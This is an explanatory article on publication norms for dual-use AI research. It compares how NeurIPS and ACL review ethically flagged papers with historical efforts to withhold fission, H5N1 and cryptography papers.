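# Publication norms for dual-use AI research: do AI's research practices weaken institutional control?

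## What is dual-use AI research, and what are publication norms for?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Publication norms are a research community's shared expectations about whether, when and in what form its members make their work public. Researchers are usually expected to publish, but when a result could help a reader do serious damage, somebody has to decide whether that expectation still holds. Publication norms are one of several tools for managing this risk. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) lists them alongside controls on access to a technology and research cultures with their own procedures for responsible work.

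The clearest example in artificial intelligence (AI) is software that looks for security flaws in other software, because defenders can use it to find and fix the same flaws that intruders can use it to find and exploit. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is very good at finding such flaws. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became common. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to break into computers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they report made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

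Speech synthesis is another example. A program that imitates a particular voice can speak for a patient who has lost their own, but it can also be used to impersonate that patient in a call to their bank. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected such systems to create new ways of impersonating people. Fraudsters now clone the voices of executives and relatives to trick victims into transferring money, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as relayed by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

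Brundage and colleagues also wrote that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". That is probably true of the field as a whole, but it doesn't help in deciding about a particular paper, because it applies equally to every paper. For research on language technology, *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. This excludes unintended harm, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful, a category in which the paper includes systems that predict which offenders will reoffend. Publication norms have to deal with the remaining case, where a reader with bad intentions misuses well-intentioned work.

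### What there is to release

People talk about publishing or withholding "the research", but an AI project produces several things, and its authors can release them separately.

| What goes out | What a reader gets | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The bare news that something works | Assurance that the goal is within reach | A method, and everything after it |
| The idea | The principle behind the method | The details, code, data and computing power |
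| The paper | A description of the method, a justification and test results | Usually code and data, and the means to run them |
| The code | Programs that train and test the model | Data, and sometimes weeks of expensive computing |
| The data | Material for training a model or for inspecting one | Code and computing power |
| The weights | The trained model's numerical parameters, so in effect the model itself | Hardware and some skill |

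Announcing a result is itself a disclosure, though an easy one to overlook. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a 2022 Oxford doctoral dissertation on attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane observes that others can start working to replicate a result independently as soon as a laboratory announces it. Researchers can announce a result and withhold nearly everything else. Carlini and colleagues did this with the flaws their model had found. More than 99% had not yet been fixed, so they described some of them only in general terms and published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld documents, which will let outsiders check later that the documents existed.

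Weights are at the other extreme, because whoever downloads them can skip the training. Even "open" models differ in what is released. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), developers often publish the weights and architecture but withhold other parts, and the risks depend on the exact combination. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts the parts by whether they provide access to the model, help analyse its risks, or help rebuild it. These groups overlap, so a laboratory can't give auditors everything they need while withholding everything imitators need. The full training data, for example, helps an auditor look for bias but is also needed to replicate the same model.

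Release also differs from use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a person with a model's weights still needs the computing infrastructure to run them. A company can also let people benefit from a model without releasing any of it. In August 2026, Anthropic began to widen access to its restricted model through security products whose users receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot send the model their own requests (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

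Researchers usually have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the decision into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). A norm can be strict about any of these and relaxed about the others.

### How AI research becomes public

AI researchers mostly publish through conferences, and Shevlane describes the usual process. Authors submit a paper of about eight pages to a large conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, other researchers review it for scientific merit, and the conference posts accepted papers on its website. Authors often also upload the paper to arXiv, a public server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), which the conferences generally tolerate. They put their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software,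 and link to it in the paper, which reviewers like to see. If the code would be too expensive to rerun, colleagues expect authors to share the trained model as well. Colleagues also expect authors to share new datasets, although Google and Facebook have kept some of theirs in-house.

This openness is useful because other people can check the result and build on it, and because the benefits spread beyond the group that did the work. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) credits early leaders of machine learning with deliberately creating the norm of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the community's 2018 backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that charges for access.

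Researchers also have career reasons to publish. Employers ask applicants for first-author conference papers, and laboratories and universities consider publications when they promote people. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) reports that organisations want speed and visibility from preprints, though it covers policy research and the motives may differ somewhat for technical work. The volume of open work is large. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on its platform in 2024, about twice the number in 2023.

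Shevlane treats these habits as a knowledge-control regime, a term from Stephen Hilgartner's study of the Human Genome Project for an arrangement that assigns rights, duties and restrictions over knowledge. Examples include patent law, military classification and the confidentiality between therapist and patient. Some regimes rest on law and others only on custom, and a regime can spread knowledge as well as restrict it. The conference system spreads knowledge. It entitles authors to a citation but gives them no say over what anyone does with their ideas. Risk to society has no particular role in this system, and proposals for new publication norms try to fill that gap.

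AI research was never completely open, though. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system others can run, and that many papers lack the detail needed for straightforward replication. Companies' technical papers on new models still typically fall short of that, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) finds that academic norms persist in the field, while teams with industry authors appear to publish less often. Brundage and colleagues found that people in AI who withheld results usually did so because of intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory is withholding a result for safety or for profit.

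### Openness against prudence

The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included academics, security researchers and OpenAI staff. They argued that sharing every new capability openly by default gives malicious people better tools, and asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it. Computer security had a precedent for this, since people who find a flaw in an important system commonly wait to disclose it until its developers can fix it. The authors listed arrangements worth studying, including risk assessments before publication in sensitive areas, access through a central provider, and sharing within a trusted group. They recommended none of these outright. They also stressed the benefits of openness and warned companies against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

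The report came out in February 2018. Later that year, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* included both positions. Clause 5.10 reads: "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all." Under clause 8.2, when a system's misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm".

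The two clauses are compatible if read strictly. One covers research and the other covers the algorithm of a dangerous system, and the drafters ranked no principle above another and expected each to limit the others. In AI, however, the algorithm is often the subject of the research paper. The declaration also doesn't specify who decides that misuse has become highly probable, so the compromise doesn't settle any actual case.

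Whittlestone and Ovadya started from these clauses and asked what people who disagree about them believe. Some value openness for its own sake. They suggested that the rest disagree because they hold different beliefs about harm, efficacy and future needs.

Open publication may arm criminals, but restriction may leave control of AI with a few rich companies and countries. The balance between these risks seems to vary by subject, and a single rule for all of AI would have to ignore that variation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that for some dangers, particularly biological ones, attackers may gain more from openness than defenders do. For software flaws, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a rough transition.

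The question of efficacy is whether withholding something achieves anything if another group will soon build it anyway. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argued that restricting the Mythos model "only buys time", since competitors were likely to develop similar capabilities. Anthropic would probably agree, since it describes the purpose of the restriction as giving defenders a "window of time". The disagreement is over how much that time is worth. A few months may be worth a lot when there are flaws to repair, but they are worth much less for a general training method, which can't be patched.

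People disagree about whether to build publication norms before they are needed. Waiting is much harder to defend now than in 2019, when the test case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first held back, and a sceptic could reasonably say that dangerous systems were far off. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted a model because of what it can already do. Proposals have also become stricter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to an authority before they publish.

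Crootof adds two considerations beyond beliefs about harm. The first is that a researcher can always publish later but cannot take back a result once it is out. This favours waiting, but anyone who always waited for this reason would never publish, since no one can foresee every misuse. The second is that a company may exaggerate a danger because secrecy suits it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* remarks of Anthropic that a firm with the leading model has little to lose by holding it back and creating some buzz. Crootof proposes that a system's makers disclose what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge their reasons. Crootof also asks whether researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh whether to publish.

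### What gives a body leverage

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 and studied three attempts to make risk a consideration in how its members share work, including the gradual release of GPT-2 and ethics review at conferences. Each attempt needed both a basis for control and risk knowledge. A *basis for control* is the position that lets an institution make decisions. A conference has one because it runs peer review, and a laboratory has one because it owns the model and employs the people who built it. *Risk knowledge* is what the institution knows about the dangers of the work, whether from written guidelines, outside studies or evidence of actual misuse.

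The basis for control also determines what can be decided. A conference can accept papers, reject them or ask for changes, but it can't control what readers do afterwards. Shevlane finds, more troublingly, that such regimes tend to choose which risks to discuss based on what they can control. They focus on dangers that depend on a paper's wording and pay very little attention to the slow build-up of capability across thousands of papers, which may be the most dangerous thing about the field.

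*Leverage* here means how much a body's decision changes what readers can obtain and when. Four conditions for leverage, summarized by this reference, follow from Shevlane's two ingredients. Later sections apply them to the bodies that might control AI publication.

1. The work must reach the institution.
2. It must do so before it is public.
3. The institution must be able to recognise the risk.
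4. Refusal must keep the work from readers or cost the author something.

An institution can lack reach through no fault of its own. For example, a conference cannot review a paper that a company never submits. Timing matters because of the irreversibility Crootof describes. If an author posts a preprint on the day of submission, then even before they start reviewing, reviewers have lost most of their power over what people can read.

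Researchers need to understand the risks of dual-use work to recognise it, and there is reason to think many don't. Even in the life sciences, which have dealt with the problem for longer, the World Health Organization warns in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise the dual-use potential of their own work. It also notes that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. Only 48 people completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe or North America, so the figures are weak evidence at best. A more basic difficulty is that AI advances in small steps. Shevlane doubts that anyone can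 usually identify one paper as the source of a danger, and a reviewer who sees one paper at a time is badly placed to notice the combined risk of many.

An institution's refusal to publish can work in two ways. If the institution holds the only copy, as a company does with an unreleased model, refusal keeps the work from readers. If copies are already circulating, refusal can still hurt the author, because researchers regard a conference paper as a bigger achievement than a preprint alone. People who have already downloaded the work still have it, but the refusal may influence what the author and their colleagues write and post next.

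## How have institutions controlled risky publications in nuclear physics, biology and cryptography?

Calling institutional control weak in AI implies that it was stronger in other fields. Nuclear physics, biology and cryptography are the obvious comparisons. In each, people with some authority tried to stop or change particular papers, and enough documents survive to judge how far they succeeded.

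### Fission papers, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he suggested that physicists show their riskiest results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers and on interviews, reports that leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea.

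News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who now lived there, wrote on 2 February to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had already responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" After weeks without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published a first result in *Nature*.

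The Columbia physicists had just sent similar findings to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to accept the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers. On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send their papers to journals, which would register them so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. The journals would not print the papers until the danger had passed, but cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts in the meantime.

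The plan to withhold results was a good one, and it nearly worked. John Tate joined in, and as editor of the *Physical Review* he handled almost every important American physics paper. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to help too, though he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

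Joliot refused. His group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported related work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless and that its authors had promised to cooperate, but Joliot still wanted to publish. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account of 1945, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who had the French side's recollections, explains it more fully. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to be first in order to raise money for their research. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

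*Nature* printed the French group's next paper on 22 April, and the Columbia physicists told the *Physical Review* to publish theirs. Scientists in Britain and Germany read the French paper and alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy. Through the *Physical Review*, Tate could control the publication of nearly all American work, but he could not stop physicists in Paris from publishing in London.

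The physicists were much better at withholding sensitive research a year later. The American government still left the matter to them. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the official uranium committee suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold one of his papers. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper whose importance for weapons Turner had not realised. In June the journal printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had also not realised their work's importance for weapons, and other scientists protested, some from as far away as Britain.

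Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A group of specialists would clear the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. Nobody in government had ordered this, and it happened about a year and a half before the United States entered World War II.

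The secrecy probably mattered. Columbia withheld a measurement relevant to building a reactor, and German researchers later got the wrong answer from their own experiments and took a harder route. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. So research results can be suppressed even without a law.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to the plan, though. France was falling to the German army, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed it. Breit's promise of later credit also only partly compensated young physicists without a reputation. Szilard had pointed out that they made a real sacrifice by not publishing, and had suggested paying them extra.

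Congress later gave the government legal power over this kind of information, but that power had limits. In 1979, a federal court used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing material on weapon design (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The government asked the court to lift the order after another source made the information public.

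### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

By 2011 American biologists had an official body to advise on such papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). That autumn it reviewed two manuscripts on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both reported laboratory-modified viruses that could spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

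In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out details that could help someone misuse them. Public health officials would learn that the virus had pandemic potential without malicious readers learning how to reproduce it.

The World Health Organization then held a technical meeting in February 2012, where the two scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

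The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the findings could help officials monitor the disease, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that a reader could put Fouchier's paper to harmful use at once, while the health benefits were further off. The experts had all read the same manuscript and questioned its author, yet they split 12 to 6 on what a reader could do with it. This suggests that an institution can meet the third condition for leverage, recognising the risk, only up to a point.

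Redaction also had a practical problem, because without a secure way to give sensitive details to people with a legitimate use for them, a redacted paper would have kept those details from public health researchers too. The whole board agreed that such a system was critically needed.

The board may also have been more willing to allow publication of the papers because it expected more control over later experiments. A US policy released the same week allowed federal agencies to ask for voluntary redaction, classify research or withdraw its funding. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* quotes Paul Keim of the NSABB, who said the policy had affected his view of the two papers because his concern had always been "what comes next".

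NIH endorsed the board's advice on 20 April, but Fouchier still could not lawfully submit the revised paper without an export licence from the Dutch government. The government required one, in line with European Union rules, because someone might use the virus or the research "for the wrong purposes", according to a ministry statement relayed by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Fouchier at one point vowed to submit without a licence, then applied under protest, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012). The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Nature* and *Science* had both published by the end of June.

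The American board could only make recommendations. The Dutch licence was legally binding on an author, and it held up one paper for about four weeks after the board had cleared it. The two governments, the board and the journals together delayed the papers by roughly half a year and got some changes to the text. The board concluded that such risks should be dealt with early in a project, and certainly before a manuscript is ready for publication.

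### Control through research money

American policy has since followed that advice by focusing on research the government funds. A 2024 policy combined the rules on dual-use research of concern (life science research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm) with the rules on pathogens that might cause pandemics. It bound researchers and institutions that took federal money for life science. It encouraged but did not require them to oversee risky computational models.

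In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded work on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives biological agents more harmful properties, and called for a new policy. The United States Government (2026) issued that policy on 20 July 2026, replacing the one from 2024. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might qualify, the researcher and their institution must assess it, and a single independent review body then advises the funding agency. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years.

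Federal funders have much more leverage than journals. They can refuse to fund an experiment before there are any results to leak, and losing federal money would be a serious problem for most university biologists.

Recognising the risk is harder under the new rules, however. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the work. The new rules can therefore cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but researchers must now judge whether their own project is covered and attest to it in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's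 *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The microbiologists' society ASM objected that the broad definitions would impede work on infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

The policy leaves three large gaps:

- **Private money.** An institution that takes federal life science funding must report risky projects that it pays for in other ways. An institution that takes none gets only strong encouragement to follow the rules, and a warning that ignoring them may hurt later applications. A ban that covers everyone would need a new law.
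- **Computational work.** Developing models or software, even to design new biological agents, falls outside the ban unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The ban does apply once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent that came out of such work. For the rest, the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, a choice that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with a funding ban.
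- **Journals.** They "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual. Nothing obliges them to do either.

As of early December 2026, the system is still in transition. The policy's timetable gave funding agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, but another passage allows 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Funding control can evidently stop research, including some that critics of the policy consider low-risk.

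### Cryptography, 1977–82

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, began to worry that open research in cryptography would lead other governments to stronger codes or reveal weaknesses in American ones. The agency wanted to control what was published, and it was better qualified to judge the risks than any journal editor.

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about an upcoming symposium that included several important cryptography papers. His letter, which gave only his home address, warned that the speakers and the IEEE might be prosecuted under arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the IEEE went ahead anyway. Faculty advisers presented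 some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The legal threat was weaker than it looked. In 1978 the Justice Department advised in an internal memorandum that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. But the memorandum was not binding, and threats under the same rules could still work. In August 1982, according to Pierce, three government departments used such threats to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. No other body in these cases removed nearly as many papers at once, and the government did it without a trial.

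The government also tried patent law. When the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida, the Patent Office ordered the invention kept secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after public protests.

Grants gave the NSA a better chance to influence publication. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, had agreed to let the agency review cryptography proposals, but kept the final decision. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The NSF funded both, but it required Adleman, as a condition of his grant, to show it any potentially classifiable results and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials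 decided whether to classify them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording of that condition and negotiated its own.

Meanwhile the American Council on Education had convened a group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, to look for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review. In 1981 it settled on a voluntary system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, deletions or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, still dissented, partly because a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

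Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and raised concerns about only two, which it settled with the authors. Pierce writes that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, but the phrase comes from a 1982 book on the NSA, so it is no more recent than Wallerstein's count. For a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, 46 is a respectable number, but MIT was already sending the agency its cryptography papers before the scheme began, so the count may overstate the scheme's effect. Most likely, a fair number of authors cooperated and the agency seldom wanted changes.

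The NSA was dissatisfied too, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might still get published and that reviewing papers while journals were also considering them was itself dangerous. It had the expertise to recognise a serious risk, but would have had no power to act if the author refused to cooperate.

### How much control the older fields had

The four conditions for leverage separate these cases fairly well.

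| Case | Did the work reach the institution? | In time? | Could it recognise the risk? | What could refusal do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | From American groups, but not from Paris | Yes | Leading physicists doubted that a bomb was near | Very little once one group published |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes, through the journals | Yes | Yes, specialists read the papers | Keep a paper within a small circle |
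| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Yes | Before publication, but after the experiments | Experts disagreed | The board could only advise; the Dutch government could block one author |
| US biology funding, 2026 | Mainly where federal money is involved | Before the experiment | Researchers judge their own work first | Deny the project federal money |
| Cryptography review, from 1981 | If the author chose to send it | During journal review | Yes | Nothing, if the author disagreed |

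Breit's committee is the only one of these that met all four conditions and kept important results hidden for long. It could appeal to the war to persuade people, and its field was small and published in a few journals. Pierce's survey of other voluntary censorship in the United States is consistent with this pattern. A press scheme in the First World War largely failed because the information appeared in publications that had not joined, while compliance with a narrow code in the Second World War was generally good.

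Cryptography was also a small field. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and warned that the government would find it far harder to judge papers in other fields. AI today has many more researchers, and they are less closely connected, so even the modest success of cryptography's voluntary review may not carry over.

Control also had drawbacks. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Some failures to suppress papers may therefore have been good outcomes. The bird flu papers could be an example, if the board's majority was right.

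Institutions in nuclear physics, biology and cryptography rarely managed to keep dangerous papers secret, so it would be unfair to fault AI's institutions for failing to do so. The older fields' institutions could often delay a paper or get it changed, and funders could refuse to pay for the next project. AI's practices weaken institutional control if they take away these more limited powers.

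## Can AI conferences stop a risky paper?

The big AI conferences are the field's closest equivalent to the physics journals that held back fission papers in 1940. Researchers send much of their best open work to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and the organisers can reject it. Since 2020 NeurIPS has also had a procedure for considering the harm a paper might do, but it has hardly ever led to a rejection.

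### How a flagged paper moves through NeurIPS

Suppose a paper describes a new way to make a chatbot write convincing scam messages. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, any of the paper's technical reviewers or its area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews, can flag it. The review form lists the concerns that justify a flag, including safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights.

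A flagged paper goes to ethics reviewers, who are volunteers. When recruiting them, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers and set aside two weeks in July for the main round. They comment on the risks and suggest ways to reduce them. The authors can read the comments and reply. The technical reviewers and area chair then weigh the ethics comments along with everything else.

Ethics reviewers can't reject papers. The call describes the main programme committee as the "sole decision-making process" and ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". But in extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the whole review, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. When that happened in the past, according to the call, the authors got detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

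If a problem is obvious, reviewers should skip the second round and go straight to the area chair. One of the handbook's examples is a paper that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. NeurIPS lets the committee either ask for a revision or reject the paper "with encouragement to submit to another conference". NeurIPS treats the missing discussion as an ordinary defect, which the authors can fix by adding one.

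Reviewers judge papers against the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which deals with dual use briefly. Under the code, researchers should release a model with a high risk of misuse with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users, and should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures when they expose a security flaw. The code has few outright bans, but it does prohibit research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal and work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Researchers are also expected to include enough information in every submission for others to reproduce the results, but a malicious reader would need the same information to use a dangerous method.

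### From impact statements to a checklist

The idea came from Brent Hecht and colleagues at the ACM Future of Computing Academy. In 2018 they complained that computer scientists wrote about the benefits of their work and left out the harms, and they proposed that peer reviewers make authors discuss both. They were worried about large social issues, including privacy, democracy and jobs. According to Shevlane, they chose peer review because papers already had to go through it.

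NeurIPS took up the proposal after critics on Twitter attacked two papers accepted at its 2019 conference. One was on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice, and the other was on guessing whether a news image came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that the previous committee had passed the problem on as one that really needed dealing with. In Shevlane's reading, the critics objected that both papers made questionable assumptions about their subject, and neither paper was obviously useful to criminals.

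For 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement, a section on the good and bad consequences the work might have for society. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it didn't apply. The requirement wasn't popular. Shevlane quotes a survey respondent who wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Still, about 90% of papers included a real statement, averaging seven sentences.

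The next year's organisers dropped the separate section. Authors now fill in a checklist that includes societal impact, and they can discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper.

Ethics review began alongside the impact statements. In 2020 the organisers appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog. The reviewers saw only flagged papers that had already done well on technical merit. In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and aimed to review every flagged paper, including those with no chance of acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) say in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they meant the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive".

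### What happened to the flagged papers

In 2020, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to ethics reviewers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic datasets, as Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. The conference accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

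In 2021, reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS. The conference accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight got in. It rejected one because the authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. A separate track for datasets rejected another, partly on ethical grounds. Shevlane counts nearly 7,000 papers that were rejected for academic reasons.

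Figures for later years are harder to find. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers, but left the decisions to the chairs of that track and didn't report them. For the following year, NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers but gave no figure for rejections. There appear to be no published outcomes for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

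These totals include concerns about consent, copyright, bias and even plagiarism, as well as possible misuse. So NeurIPS has probably rejected still fewer papers because a reader might misuse them, and possibly none.

A low number of rejections would be fine if few submissions were dangerous and reviewers could be trusted to spot them, but there is good evidence that reviewers can't. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to measure how random its decisions were. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, use this experiment to estimate that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. Ethics flags were even less consistent. One committee flagged 23 of the papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced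 an average overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random. Still, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

The ethics specialists didn't agree much either. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, one reviewer saw an issue and the other didn't in about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews. In another third, neither saw an issue, so the flag was a false alarm. The organisers also had to run keyword searches late in the process, which found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices.

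The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, is more selective about which papers reviewers flag for ethics review. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) states that reviewers must justify each flag and that too many flags might hold back valuable research. Under these guidelines, a dataset's potential for dual use is not enough by itself to require a full ethics review.

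The results look much like those at NeurIPS. Reviewers and area chairs at NAACL, ACL's North American conference, flagged about 150 papers in 2021. The chairs accepted seven conditionally and later rejected one of them, according to Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers for the main 2024 conference, 75 of which needed a full ethics review. The ethics committee recommended rejecting four. But ACL authors choose a conference after they get their reviews, and only one of the four papers went on to the 2024 conference, which rejected it. The conference also received seven papers with serious issues that did not lead the committee to recommend rejection, and accepted three.

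### Why conferences so rarely refuse

Drawing on the interviews and published ethics reviews, Shevlane argues that rejection is a harsh penalty. If reviewers rejected every paper they expected to do more harm than good, they might have to reject a great many, and the researchers who attend the conference would be extremely upset. The field also has no agreed way to predict whether a paper will do more harm than good. Shevlane concludes that ethics review has to pass about 99% of papers, whatever the real level of risk.

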